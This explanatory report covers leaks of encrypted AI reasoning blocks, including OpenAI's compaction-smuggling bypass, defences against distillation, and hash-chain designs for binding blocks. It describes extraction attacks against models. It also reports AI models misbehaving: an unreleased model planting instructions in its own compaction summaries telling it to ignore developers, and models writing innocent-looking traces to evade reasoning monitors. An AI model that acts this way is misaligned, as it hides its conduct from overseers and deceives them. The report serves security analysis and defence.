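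Private logs may well contain worse leaks than public ones. The researchers assume so because companies' agents handle more sensitive material than people choose to publish, but they didn't test any private logs. An attacker would also have to get hold of those logs first.

### What the patches do for old logs

The July attack stopped working in August, so someone who downloaded a public log last spring can no longer use that attack to read the log's blocks through Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.6 Luna. But the blocks haven't changed, and any server that has the key and is set up to use it can still read them. A reader's comment under Schneier on Security's *Stealing AI Reasoning Traces* (2026) quotes a warning from the security company NSFOCUS that logs shared before the fix could still be decoded. The quoted passage doesn't mention a test, but the reasoning is sound.

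Context binding can protect only new blocks, because the provider has to include the account or conversation when it encrypts a block. Old blocks contain neither, according to Panfilov and colleagues, so the server can't check whether the person submitting one is its owner or a stranger who copied the log. If the block's header names the model, the server can still refuse to pass an old Opus block to Haiku, but that check wouldn't stop a stranger from submitting it to Opus.

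Nobody seems to have published a test of old public logs against the patched servers. When Javaheri and colleagues replayed reasoning through Azure in September, they used reasoning they had generated themselves, so their result doesn't show whether Azure would have decrypted blocks from somebody else's old log.

### Retiring the old keys

Panfilov and colleagues write in the appendix to their paper that the only retroactive remedy is to retire the keys. A provider would encrypt new blocks with a new key, and its servers would refuse every block made with an old one. Old blocks would then be useless to everyone, whatever prompt an attacker used. This doesn't depend on binding, so a provider could do it straight away.

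The drawback is that it shuts out a block's owner as well as a thief. A customer who resumed a stored session would keep the visible messages but lose the model's earlier reasoning. This may hardly matter for a finished conversation, but it would matter more for an agent paused in the middle of a tool call, where Anthropic requires the software to return the blocks. OpenAI's compaction items could be a bigger problem still. If OpenAI encrypts them with the same keys, customers would lose the condensed conversation itself.

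The researchers propose a transition period to soften this. For a fixed time, the servers would accept both old and new blocks, and customers could submit their archives to have old blocks reissued in the new format. The provider would first check that the customer owned the original session. After the deadline, the servers would reject any block still in the old format.

The ownership check is the weak point of this plan. The old blocks don't record who made them, so the provider would need another record of the session. It may have none for customers with Zero Data Retention, and someone who had scraped a log could submit it and claim to be the owner. The old blocks would also stay readable until the deadline, so a long transition would give both customers and attackers more time to use them.

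The researchers also suggest that providers could revoke individual blocks after spotting a suspicious replay. A provider could go further by collecting the logs on GitHub and Hugging Face and revoking every block in them. This would leave most customers unaffected, but it would miss logs the provider couldn't find, including private copies of files that have since disappeared from the web. Retiring the keys would cover those logs too. Neither measure helps if someone decoded a log before August and kept the text.

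None of the three companies appears to have announced retiring its old keys. Luca Beurer-Kellner, a co-author of the paper, wrote a post about it on Snyk's website that describes the fixes as stricter validation of blocks and doesn't mention keys. O’Shei's summary of OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November, lists binding and a scan for leaked reasoning in the model's tool calls, but doesn't mention old keys.

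The failure of the July attack doesn't show whether old blocks can still be decrypted. Retiring old keys wouldn't stop an attacker from replaying a fresh block, so the companies must have changed something else, whether or not they also changed keys. A provider could have retired its old keys without announcing it. Until a provider says it has, it's safest to assume that its servers can still decrypt old blocks.

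### What users should do

Anyone who has shared a log with its reasoning blocks should assume that everything the model reasoned about is now public. In the Snyk post, Beurer-Kellner advises treating this information as breached even if a company has only stored the log or shared it internally.

The first step is to replace any password or key that the agent could have seen, even if it doesn't appear in the visible text, so that the old one stops working. Deleting the log should come second, because other people may already have copies, and a deleted file can remain in a GitHub project's history. A home address or a customer list can't be replaced in the same way, so the people affected may need to be told.

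The paper recommends stripping out all reasoning blocks before sharing a log if the agent has seen secrets or private information. For future logs, it makes more sense to do this every time, because users can't read the blocks and the model's memory may have added things they never typed. Readers can still follow what the agent did from the visible conversation. The main loss is that nobody can resume the session with the model's earlier reasoning intact.

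It's also better to remove secrets with an ordinary search-and-replace program than to ask the agent to do it, and to work on a copy that no longer contains the blocks. The researchers add that raw logs don't belong in shared code repositories, and that nobody should store confidential information in encrypted reasoning.

### What the platforms did

Panfilov and colleagues reported the flaw to the AI companies, as well as to Hugging Face and Microsoft, which owns GitHub. They included early results from the scan to help reduce the risk to the people affected. None of the platforms appears to have said publicly whether it used these results to remove logs, warn their owners or check new uploads for reasoning blocks.

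Checking uploads would be worthwhile, particularly at Hugging Face, where agent logs are a recognized type of dataset. For example, cfahlgren1's *hermes-agent-traces*, a small collection there, has the format label "Traces". A tool that searches uploads for passwords can't read an encrypted block, but it could recognize the block and warn the uploader.

The paper doesn't describe any direct contact with the people whose data turned up in the scan. The owners of those 126 credentials probably depended on the platforms and the AI companies to tell them about the leak.

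## How did OpenAI's August fix fail, and what replaced it?

OpenAI's August fix restricted reasoning blocks but left compaction items exploitable. These are encrypted, condensed conversations that its servers also send to customers. Xint found this gap the same month, and OpenAI closed it on 23 October and paid a $6,000 bounty. Becker published the finding three days later under the name "compaction smuggling". In November, OpenAI announced a broader set of defenses. Its test results show a very large improvement, but only for its top models.

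### What the August check missed

OpenAI's August fix stopped its server from passing GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning blocks to other models. This was not enough, because compaction items could also carry reasoning from one model to another.

The model that condenses a conversation reads the earlier reasoning in plain text. Xint had Sol condense a conversation that contained Sol's own reasoning. The request passed the August check because the reasoning stayed with the model that had produced it. Sol copied the reasoning into the condensed version, and the server encrypted the result as a compaction item. Other models could read that item, and two older, cheaper ones, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, wrote out its contents.

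It's a bit like a library that never lends a manuscript but lets readers take photocopies home.

Each part of this design makes sense alone, but together they let the reasoning be condensed into an item that didn't carry the original restriction. The compaction model needs the earlier reasoning because the condensed version may otherwise lose conclusions that later work depends on. Customers may want to condense a conversation with one model and continue it with another, so it helps if several models can read the result.

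Customers could also tell the compaction model what to keep. In earlier work called GhostCompact, Xint had shown that a customer could make the compaction step perform unrelated tasks, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Let Researchers Bypass Hidden Reasoning Protections* (2026).

The new route was easier than the July attack in one respect. Panfilov and colleagues had needed GPT-5.6 Luna, which resisted, but Xint could use much older models that simply repeated what they received.

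In another respect, the attack should have been harder, because Xint needed a strong model to copy out its own reasoning. Sol did so, probably because compaction is meant to preserve information, which makes an instruction to preserve the reasoning look much like an ordinary request. OpenAI's usage-policy filters didn't stop the attack either.

### How much did Xint show?

The technique worked at every reasoning setting Xint tried, from minimal to maximum. But Xint extracted reasoning this way only from Sol, and didn't check GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released in September.

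Xint also had no original text to compare with its copies. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o produced the same text from the same item, so they probably copied it correctly. But Sol could have reworded the reasoning while condensing it, in which case both older models would have copied the reworded version.

Token counts don't settle this. In Becker's example, the compaction item was 612 tokens long, about 50% longer than the 405-token reasoning, but the formatting Xint asked for may account for the difference.

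The text's style is better evidence. Becker's excerpt begins "We need solve. Need enumerate triples positions", which resembles the GPT-5 reasoning that Panfilov and colleagues decoded and doesn't read like a tidied-up summary.

Xint extracted reasoning only from its own requests and, according to The Hacker News, did not claim it could extract other users' reasoning. The finding therefore concerns distillation more than privacy.

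Becker writes that the flaw allowed large-scale distillation. This is plausible, since a program could repeat the process for any number of tasks. But Mascellino (2026) points out in *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers* that Xint reported no attempt to train a model on the results. It is also not known whether anyone else used the technique before OpenAI fixed the flaw.

They would have had time, because even if Xint found the flaw on the last day of August, it stayed open for more than seven weeks afterwards. It was apparently still open on 30 September, when OpenAI announced that it had dealt with the July campaign and fixed decryption across conversations.

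### The October fix

OpenAI did not describe its October fix publicly. It may have removed the reasoning from what the compaction model reads, trained or filtered that model so that it no longer copies reasoning, or limited which models accept the finished item. Removing the reasoning would permanently close this route but make the condensed conversation somewhat worse. A filter would reduce quality less, but an attacker might find a way past it.

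Xint argued that fixing compaction alone may not be enough, because any step on the server that reads decrypted reasoning and follows a customer's instructions could leak that reasoning.

Compaction had also caused OpenAI a different problem. In September, according to Mascellino, the company reported that during training an unreleased model had, in rare cases, written unauthorized instructions into its own compaction summaries. One was to ignore messages from developers. No outside attacker was involved, but customers can't read compaction items, so a developer who received one containing such an instruction would have no direct way to notice.

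### OpenAI's November defenses

OpenAI published *Combatting adversarial distillation* on 20 November, three days after releasing GPT-6.2 Astra. The fullest account of its contents is *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. Some of OpenAI's defenses apply to individual requests and others to groups of accounts.

OpenAI starts by training the model to recognize and refuse attempts to extract its reasoning. The training material includes attacks that worked in the past. OpenAI also has to teach the model to keep answering ordinary requests for an explanation, such as a student's question about how to solve an equation.

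One classifier then checks what the customer sends for extraction attempts, and another checks what the model returns for leaked reasoning. The second also checks tool calls, which are requests for the customer's software to do something, such as run a search. Otherwise, it could miss reasoning that a model put into the search terms while giving a harmless answer.

With GPT-6.2, OpenAI also ties reasoning to the conversation that produced it, so its API drops the reasoning that follows an edited message. This stops the attack O'Shei describes, in which an attacker changes the earlier conversation to make the model more likely to explain its earlier reasoning. It would probably have blocked Xint's test too, because Xint sent the reasoning back without the full original conversation.

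OpenAI also stops older, less protected families of models from reading newer models' reasoning. 日本時事新聞 describes this rule in terms of a model's generation and doesn't mention size. Luna, which decoded Sol's blocks in July, belonged to the same generation as Sol, so a rule about older families wouldn't have stopped it. OpenAI may have a separate rule for small models of the same generation, such as the one it seems to have introduced in August.

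For large campaigns, OpenAI looks for links between accounts and acts against whole groups. This affects between several thousand and tens of thousands of accounts a week, a number that rose sharply over the summer. The 15,000 suspicious users in the July campaign would fall within that weekly range. OpenAI said it would soon disclose another operation it had recently stopped.

New usage policies took effect on the day of the announcement. They explicitly forbid attempts to extract protected reasoning, as well as using OpenAI's models to prepare, grade or select training data for a competing model. The second ban covers even people who do this work for others and train no model themselves. Businesses now need OpenAI's approval to resell direct access to its models, but not to use a model for a feature in an app. The policies won't deter anyone already using fraudulent accounts, but they give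 OpenAI clearer grounds for acting against resellers and data suppliers.

### What is a full trace worth?

This effort is worthwhile only if a full reasoning trace is much more useful to a competitor than the summary customers can already see. To test this, OpenAI had an Astra-class model work through programming and defensive security tasks, then trained two student models from the same starting point. One learned from summaries of the Astra-class model's reasoning and the other from the full traces. Both then received a little reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on problems and is rewarded for correct answers.

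The students took two security tests, SEC-bench Pro and ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can exploit known weaknesses in the kind of software browsers use. The largest reasoning allowance was about 520,000 weighted tokens.

| Test | Reasoning allowance | Reinforcement learning | Trained on summaries | Trained on full traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Largest | Before | 13.9% | 20.3% |
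| ExploitBench | Largest | After | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| ExploitBench | About 16,000 tokens | After | 18.0% | 13.6% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Largest | Before | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Largest | After | 30.6% | 38.4% |

The student trained on full traces did better on both tests when it had a large token budget for reasoning, but worse on ExploitBench when the budget was small. Perhaps it had learned to reason at length and ran out of tokens before it finished.

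Reinforcement learning also raised the SEC-bench Pro score of the student that saw only summaries from 1.5% to 30.6%, and narrowed its gap to the other student from 11.8 points to 7.8. On ExploitBench, though, the gap widened from 6.4 points to 9.8. OpenAI concluded that protecting reasoning limits how much capability a competitor can copy, and said it would repeat the experiment with other students and training methods.

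*Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article by 许 on a Chinese financial news site, reports that Anthropic got a similar result with Claude Opus 4.8. A student model trained on full traces scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%.

Both companies have an interest in showing that their secrecy is worthwhile, but the results are believable and fairly modest. Training on stolen full traces raised a student model's score by roughly 8 to 10 points. A competitor that never gets past the encryption can still learn a great deal from summaries.

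### From 54.0% to 0.2%

To test its defenses, OpenAI used six AI models as attackers. They could see only what an outside customer sees, and changed their approach depending on how the target responded. OpenAI separately measured how often they obtained reasoning about an earlier question in the conversation and about the current one. 日本時事新聞 gives the average success rates.

| Reasoning the attacker wanted | GPT-6 Astra with its launch safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra with updated safeguards |
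|---|---|---|
| From an earlier question | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| About the current question | 22.9% | 0.9% |

The GPT-6 Astra column may be more revealing, because OpenAI released that model in September, after the August fix, and the attackers still got its earlier reasoning more than half the time. The fix stopped other models from reading a block, but did little to stop a model from revealing its own reasoning.

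If the 16,000 prompts from the peak of the July campaign had succeeded at the old rate for earlier questions, the operators would have obtained about 8,600 traces, compared with 32 at the new rate. This gives only a sense of the improvement's scale, because their prompts may have been better or worse than those in the test.

One attacking model could also have succeeded much more often than the 0.2% average. If the six models counted equally and five of them always failed, the sixth would have succeeded 1.2% of the time.

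It is hard to tell what helped because OpenAI changed both the model and the safeguards between the two measurements. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's safety report, in which the company said it had seen "regressions in jailbreak resistance" in the new models and had adjusted when they refuse high-risk requests. If the models hadn't become harder to manipulate in general, the gains probably came from the safeguards aimed at reasoning. OpenAI has begun adding some of these safeguards to GPT-6 Astra, so repeating the test on that model would help separate their effect from that of the model change.

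Reasoning from earlier questions used to be easier to recover than reasoning about the current question, and now it is slightly harder. This is expected, because tying reasoning to its conversation doesn't protect a model's reasoning about the current question. Later papers have also recovered reasoning without replaying blocks between models.

The published results don't cover any smaller models, including GPT-6.2 Sol, the less capable model that OpenAI released alongside GPT-6.2 Astra, and the cheaper Terra and Luna lines. They also don't show whether a small model would write out Astra's reasoning if given it. The main lesson of the July attack was that smaller models were easier targets, and the success rates can't show whether that is still true.

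### What the new defenses cost

Developers lose the model's reasoning when they edit a message, shorten a tool's output or change the settings partway through a conversation. As with Anthropic's check, the model may then have to redo its work, and its answers can get worse. OpenAI recommends that software only add to the end of a conversation.

When a conversation gets too long for that, developers can use OpenAI's compaction service, which keeps the reasoning that comes afterwards. Developers who used to shorten conversations themselves now have a good reason to switch to compaction, so its security matters more than it did in August.

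O'Shei objects to hiding the reasoning at all. Customers pay for it, and it is often the first sign that an automated agent has stopped following its instructions. Someone who can read it may be able to stop the agent before it deletes something important. The complaint is fair, but the November changes take little away from ordinary customers, who already saw only summaries. Customers who had persuaded a model to explain its thinking in detail may find that it does so less often.

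The raw reasoning may also be getting less reliable as a warning. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI found that, in some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

In its announcement, OpenAI didn't report how often the new defenses block legitimate requests. This omission is important because a company can more easily achieve a very low attack success rate if it is willing to block many legitimate requests too.

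### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic reported in October that its new classifiers wrongly block fewer than one request in a thousand. An agent that sends 100 requests during a long job could still have up to about a 10% chance of at least one wrongful block, if the errors are independent.

The classifiers work in two stages. 许 reports that their protection is close to the standard Anthropic applies to requests for help with biological weapons. Anthropic uses them on its main commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5 and 5.5, and Fable 5 and 5.1. The article doesn't mention any Haiku model, including Haiku 4.5, which was the decoder in the July attack, but its list may be incomplete.

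Anthropic also lowers usage limits for accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning. Since 24 September, it has again charged customers for requests blocked by a classifier if that classifier's error rate is below 0.1%. This makes repeated attempts more expensive, but honest customers sometimes pay for requests that Anthropic shouldn't have blocked. The company has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attack.

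These measures cost Anthropic money too, because distillers are paying customers. Anthropic says it turned away "meaningful revenue", involving trillions of tokens, and that it is easier for a company to do nothing.

In return, "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers" is now 10 to 100 times lower, according to a statement quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). This equals the 90% to 99% reduction that Anthropic calls early evidence.

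Anthropic's figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's, because OpenAI measured how often attacks succeeded in a controlled test, while Anthropic estimated how much reasoning real distillers were still getting. Anthropic's estimate reflects what attackers actually do, but it misses any extraction that Anthropic fails to notice, and it would also fall if distillers moved to another company's models. Neither company reported a separate result for replaying a strong model's block to a smaller one.

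Google's position is less clear. 日本時事新聞 compared OpenAI's defenses with those of its competitors but gave only Anthropic as an example. Google may have tightened its servers without announcing it, as it apparently did in August, but the figures from OpenAI and Anthropic don't show how well Gemini now protects its reasoning.

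## What would a complete fix require?

No change to the encryption can fix the flaw completely, because the model has to read its earlier reasoning in plain text and may repeat it. Providers can still limit where a block works, which prevents most of the easy attacks, though each limit has a drawback for ordinary customers.

### Five designs compared

| Design | What it stops | What still gets through | Main cost |
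|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the trace on the server and give the customer an ID | Decoding from old logs, once the provider deletes the trace | Asking for the reasoning in the original conversation | Storage, and conflict with contracts that forbid it |
| Bind blocks to an account | Strangers decoding or planting blocks | Customers replaying their own blocks | Lost reasoning after a move to another account |
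| Bind blocks to a conversation | Moving one block into a new conversation | Resending the whole conversation | Editing old messages invalidates later blocks |
| Reject blocks from other models | Using a smaller sibling model as the decoder | Getting the original model to repeat itself | Lost reasoning after a model switch |
| Delete the reasoning after each turn | Replay in any later turn | Leaks during the turn itself | The model has to redo earlier work |

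Keeping traces on the server prevents replay only if the server also checks who is using a trace's ID and with which model. Panfilov and colleagues write that server storage rules out replay because the customer no longer holds the encrypted text, but a customer can copy an ID as easily as an encrypted block. If the server looked up Opus 4.8's reasoning for a request to Haiku 4.5, the July attack would still work. The main advantage of server storage is that the provider can delete traces, which makes their IDs in old logs useless.

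Zero Data Retention is the obstacle to a complete fix. *The silent data leak hidden inside encrypted reasoning traces of frontier AI models* (TechTalks, 2026) gives it as the reason for the stateless design. A provider could store traces for customers without Zero Data Retention, but it would then have to run two systems.

Binding blocks to an account is the easiest of the five fixes to implement, since the login already identifies the customer and the server needs no new records. It mostly protects privacy. It doesn't stop distillers from reusing blocks they generated on their own accounts, because those blocks pass the check. Anthropic's version helps a little against distillation, because on its newer models the API can ignore blocks from an account that is no longer in good standing.

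Account binding would affect some legitimate customers. In *How stateless is reasoning.encrypted_content?*, a developer asks whether one conversation can alternate between OpenAI, Microsoft's Azure and a reseller to spread the load. With account binding, each move would lose the reasoning unless the companies could link the accounts.

Deleting the reasoning is the most thorough fix, and Panfilov and colleagues note that several providers support it, including as an option in recent Qwen models. Ignoring old reasoning gave none of the same protection. According to AWS's *Extended thinking*, the API ignored reasoning from previous turns with older Claude models. But customers still received the reasoning blocks, and other models could read them.

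Deletion suits short chats better than agents. An agent's turn can include hundreds of tool calls, and the model needs its reasoning between them, so either the server must store the trace until the turn ends or the customer must still receive a block. Anthropic has moved away from deletion, and its newer models, now including Haiku 5.5, keep the reasoning from all turns by default, according to its *Context editing*.

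### The hash chain

Panfilov and colleagues propose a way to bind blocks to both an account and a conversation. With the symbols simplified, their formula is

$$A_{n+1} = H\big(u \parallel s \parallel H(R_n \parallel x_2) \parallel x_1\big)$$

- $H$ is the hash function, which computes a fingerprint.
- $\parallel$ means joining two pieces of text end to end.
- $u$ identifies the account, and $s$ the conversation.
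- $R_n$ is the reasoning in block number $n$.
- $x_1$ and $x_2$ are salts, extra values mixed into the hashes. The paper doesn't explain them, but salts normally stop people from guessing a text and confirming the guess by hashing it.
- $A_{n+1}$ is the resulting fingerprint, which the server uses as associated data when it encrypts the next block.

The paper uses $\tau$ for both $R$ and $A$, which is slightly confusing because one is a text and the other is a fingerprint.

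Decryption fails unless the server can recompute the same $A_{n+1}$, which requires the right account, conversation and preceding block.

### A three-turn example

Suppose Ana asks Opus 4.8 for the largest prime divisor of 8139881, then asks the same about a second number, then asks for the sum of the two answers. The server labels this conversation A. The first two answers each come with a block, and Ana's software sends both blocks back with the third question.

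The server starts with block 1. No block comes before it, so its associated data depends only on Ana's account, conversation A and a fixed starting value. The server decrypts block 1 and uses the reasoning inside to compute the associated data for block 2.

| Where block 2 arrives | What the server puts in the formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's third turn | Ana, conversation A, reasoning from block 1 | Accepted |
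| Ben's account, after Ben copies the block | Ben, and whatever conversation Ben sends | Rejected |
| A new conversation of Ana's, called B | Ana, conversation B, no preceding block | Rejected |
| Conversation A, which Ana sends again from the beginning | Ana, conversation A, reasoning from block 1 | Accepted |

Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge the gap in the last row. Ana can resend the entire conversation in order and add a request for the reasoning at the end. Every value matches, because legitimate software also resends the conversation with a new message at the end on every turn.

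They argue that the chain still makes attacks much more expensive, since an attacker now needs a full session instead of a single block. That helps against someone who has found a stray block in a log, but it hardly affects a distiller, who can limit each session to one question and one block. Resending a 500-token question with each of 10,000 blocks would add about $5 to the $720 that the researchers estimated for decoding the blocks with Haiku 4.5.

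The formula also leaves out the model. Ana could resend conversation A to a smaller sibling model, and the server would treat this as an ordinary switch to a cheaper model, which the researchers designed the chain to allow. Stopping the kind of attack they ran in July would therefore require a separate model check, which they recommend in the main part of their paper.

A stateless server has no list of conversations, so it has to get the session ID from somewhere. If the customer's software supplies it, Ana can label a new conversation "A". The formula also has no term for the visible messages, although the paper says the chain covers user turns too. With that formula, an attacker could change the questions around a block without breaking the chain. Anthropic describes editing earlier turns as a common distillation technique.

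Anthropic's conversation check avoids both problems because everything it compares is in the request. It requires no session ID, because the text identifies the conversation. But the customer can still resend all of that text unchanged.

### Branching, compaction and switching models

Panfilov and colleagues chose a chain because they thought tying blocks to the complete earlier transcript would break three normal uses: branching a conversation to try two continuations, compacting a long one, and switching to a cheaper model partway through.

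The objection is weaker for branching than the researchers suggest. If Ana returns to the end of turn 2 and asks a different third question, everything that precedes blocks 1 and 2 is unchanged, so a check on the transcript should accept them. A new session ID for the branch would cause a problem, so they let a branch inherit the chain up to the point where it splits.

Switching models doesn't change the transcript either, but it does conflict with the model check, which has to reject some switches to be useful. Anthropic's one-way rule for Fable 5 is one compromise.

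Compaction is the hard case because it deliberately replaces the earlier text that the check relies on. According to OpenRouter, a service that resells many companies' models, summarizing the older turns while keeping the recent ones can cause a mismatch with Claude Fable 5.1, because the recent blocks now follow different text. Replacing the whole history with one summary never causes a mismatch, since no old blocks remain.

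Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's tool for testing models, has a setting that shortens long conversations by deleting old reasoning and then old tool results. By default, it keeps the reasoning from the latest turn and the three most recent tool results. This is a sensible way to save space, but a strict check would reject the remaining reasoning because the history before it has changed.

One solution is for the provider to make the edits. According to Anthropic's documentation, the remaining blocks stay valid if Anthropic's server clears old material. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* says that recent turns can keep their reasoning when Claude writes the summary on request. Developers who use their own summarizer can keep those turns, but not the reasoning in them. Letting the provider make the edits gives developers a working system but makes them more dependent on the provider.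 The provider must also secure its compaction service, as OpenAI found when its compaction items leaked reasoning.

### Proving order and proving completeness

The researchers distinguish two things a server might need to prove about a conversation: that block 1 came before block 4, and that nothing between them is missing.

Order is easier to preserve than completeness during compaction. If Ana deletes blocks 2 and 3, block 1 still came before block 4, but the sequence is no longer complete. With a simple chain, the server can't distinguish an innocent deletion from a suspicious one. Under the formula, it checks each block against its immediate predecessor, so without block 3 it can't compute the associated data for block 4.

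If someone keeps the short inner hash of a deleted block, the server can use it in place of the block's contents. This may be why the formula has one hash inside another. The paper doesn't say this explicitly, but it recommends a structure that uses the same idea more systematically.

This is a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until only one, the root, is left. For four blocks with hashes $h_1$ to $h_4$,

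$$\text{root} = H\big(H(h_1 \parallel h_2) \parallel H(h_3 \parallel h_4)\big)$$

Changing any block changes the root. Suppose compaction replaces turns 1 and 2 with a summary. Ana's software keeps blocks 3 and 4, plus the combined hash of the two deleted blocks, $H(h_1 \parallel h_2)$. The server hashes blocks 3 and 4, combines the result with that stored hash, and compares it with the root. If they match, blocks 3 and 4 belong to this conversation and nothing is missing between them.

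If Ana instead keeps blocks 1 and 4 and replaces blocks 2 and 3 with $h_2$ and $h_3$, the server can confirm the order of the remaining blocks and detect that two are missing. It can then accept or reject the gap, depending on how strict it needs to be.

The proofs stay small. In a conversation of 1,000 blocks, checking one block takes about ten extra hashes, or 320 bytes if each hash is 32 bytes.

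In this proposal the provider keeps the root, so the API is no longer completely stateless. The root takes up only 32 bytes per conversation and doesn't reveal the text. Whether a customer with Zero Data Retention would accept this depends on their contract. The server could instead give the customer the root in a tamper-proof form, but the customer could then send back an out-of-date one.

The tree doesn't close the main gap. A customer who resends the whole conversation will produce the correct root.

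### Could servers accept each block only once?

Panfilov and colleagues also list a requirement that would close this gap: the server should never accept the same block twice, either in one conversation or across several. Taken literally, this requirement would break the providers' APIs.

Developers who manage their own conversations should include the reasoning items in later turns, according to OpenAI's API specification, which a developer quotes in *How to use reasoning.encrypted_content with store=False (stateless)*. In the three-turn example, block 1 goes to the server with the second question and again with the third. The rule would reject it with the third question, although Ana has done nothing unusual.

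The problem grows with the length of the conversation. If each turn produces one block, a conversation of $n$ turns involves $n(n-1)/2$ block submissions, of which only $n-1$ are first uses. In a 50-turn conversation, the server would reject 1,176 of 1,225 submissions. It would also have to keep a record of every block it had ever accepted.

A looser rule might work, in which the server issues a fresh copy of every block with each answer and lets the old copies expire. A customer could then continue a conversation only from its latest state, which would prevent a distiller from going back to an old one. But the rule would also prevent honest customers from branching a conversation, and a dropped connection could leave them with blocks that no longer work. It also wouldn't stop anyone from asking for the reasoning on the next turn.

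As a more practical substitute, the researchers suggest flagging accounts that rapidly submit the same block in many different conversations, which an honest customer has few reasons to do.

They also want servers to ensure that the nonce, a random number used to encrypt each block, never repeats. In common encryption schemes, two blocks with the same key and nonce can reveal information about each other's contents. Green wrote in *Let’s talk about encrypted reasoning* that Anthropic's 12-byte nonces were "probably a bit too short". If a provider encrypted a trillion blocks with one key and random 12-byte nonces, the chance of any repeat would be about 1 in 160,000. Using a separate key for each customer would make that chance far smaller without requiring a server to remember every nonce.

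### What encryption can't do

Suppose a provider adopts all the workable parts of this. Each block works only for one account, one model and one unchanged conversation, and blocks from before the fix are useless because the provider has retired its old keys. When Ana asks her fourth question, the server must still decrypt blocks 1 to 3 and give the reasoning to the model so that it can continue its work. The model also reads Ana's question, and the encryption doesn't control how the model responds to it.

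The operators of the July campaign against OpenAI exploited the same weakness. Binding limits the models, accounts and conversations in which someone can try to exploit it, but some will remain as long as the model reads its earlier reasoning.

Even deleting the reasoning after each turn would not fix the flaw completely. The model can still read its reasoning while it writes the current answer, so a customer can try to extract it during that turn. Green's side channel, based on the length of the reasoning, would also still work.

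The remaining defenses act on what the model writes. Providers can train models to refuse, and they can compare each answer with the trace before sending the answer. The server has both texts at that moment, so it doesn't need to store either. Panfilov and colleagues also propose detecting leaks that got through by comparing text found in public or in abuse reports with decoded reasoning. That works only if the provider has the reasoning, which is difficult when it can't keep a customer's data.

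These defenses can make leaks rare, but they can't perfectly distinguish leaking hidden reasoning from explaining an answer. If a student asks how the model factored 8139881, a good answer lists the primes it tried, which also appear in the hidden trace. A model that never revealed anything about its reasoning would be bad at explaining its answers.

### Should companies hide the reasoning at all?

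If companies published their models' reasoning, there would be nothing to extract. Panfilov and colleagues raise this possibility and find evidence on both sides.

The companies' main argument for keeping reasoning secret is that it hinders distillation, which they present as a safety problem as well as a commercial one. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a copied model may gain the original's capabilities without its safeguards, and considers extracting reasoning one of the most urgent forms of distillation. Anthropic gives cyberattacks and weapons development as examples of what those safeguards prevent. The danger is real, but secrecy only partly reduces it, because competitors also learn a great deal from answers and summaries.

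Secrecy also lets a model reason about dangerous subjects without the user seeing it, as in the car-theft example. The company then doesn't have to train the model to keep its trace harmless, and that training would make the trace less useful for monitoring. OpenAI calls keeping its models' reasoning open to monitoring "a core goal of the research program".

Customers, meanwhile, can't inspect or clean the blocks that hold their data. Panfilov and colleagues conclude that hiding users' data from them while leaving it open to extraction "provides neither privacy nor security". The patches make extraction harder for strangers, but customers still can't read the blocks.

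A provider could let customers inspect the trace by returning it as readable text, with a tag that lets the server detect tampering. But a customer checking for leaked passwords and a distiller collecting training data both want the full trace from their own account, and the provider often can't tell them apart.

Short of full access to hidden traces, Panfilov and colleagues want providers at least to tell customers when a trace contains personal information and to explain exactly how the encryption protects it. A provider could scan each trace and attach a note such as "contains an API key". That would help customers clean their logs and reveal almost nothing to distillers.

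### Can users rely on the summaries?

Panfilov and colleagues found "a considerable number" of summaries that misrepresented the reasoning they were supposed to give users some view of. Their published example is the geometry problem in which Opus 4.8 gave the answer, 60, before doing any work. In the rest of the decoded excerpt, Opus attributes the problem to a 2019 competition, although it comes from 2025, then doubts its answer, considers another number and decides to calculate after all. The summary mentions none of this.

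This matters to anyone using the summary to judge how far to trust an answer. On a new problem, a solution the model worked out deserves more confidence than one it half remembered. The steps in the summary may all appear later in the trace, so the fault could be in what the summary left out. The researchers say other summaries turned barely readable reasoning into tidy prose, which hides a different warning sign.

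The finding was incidental, and the researchers don't report how many summaries they checked or what share were misleading. The companies could easily measure how often summaries mislead, because they have both the traces and the summaries. They could also train the summarizing model to include the guesses and doubts in the traces, which would make summaries more accurate without revealing the traces themselves.

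Reading the trace itself wouldn't always reveal why a model gave its answer, because researchers have known for years that a model's written reasoning can differ from what produced the answer. When told to get past automated monitors, OpenAI's Astra models sometimes succeeded by writing traces that looked innocent. Such traces could fool human readers too.

Wider access to reasoning traces would let more people examine them. In their post for Snyk, Panfilov and colleagues describe what outsiders could study during the short time when the traces were readable, including how models reason about their own alignment and about the graders scoring them. Researchers outside the companies normally have almost none of this material, which is a good argument for giving them access. Companies could do this without showing every trace to every customer. They could give vetted researchers access to current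 models' reasoning and publish the reasoning of older models, from which competitors have less to gain.
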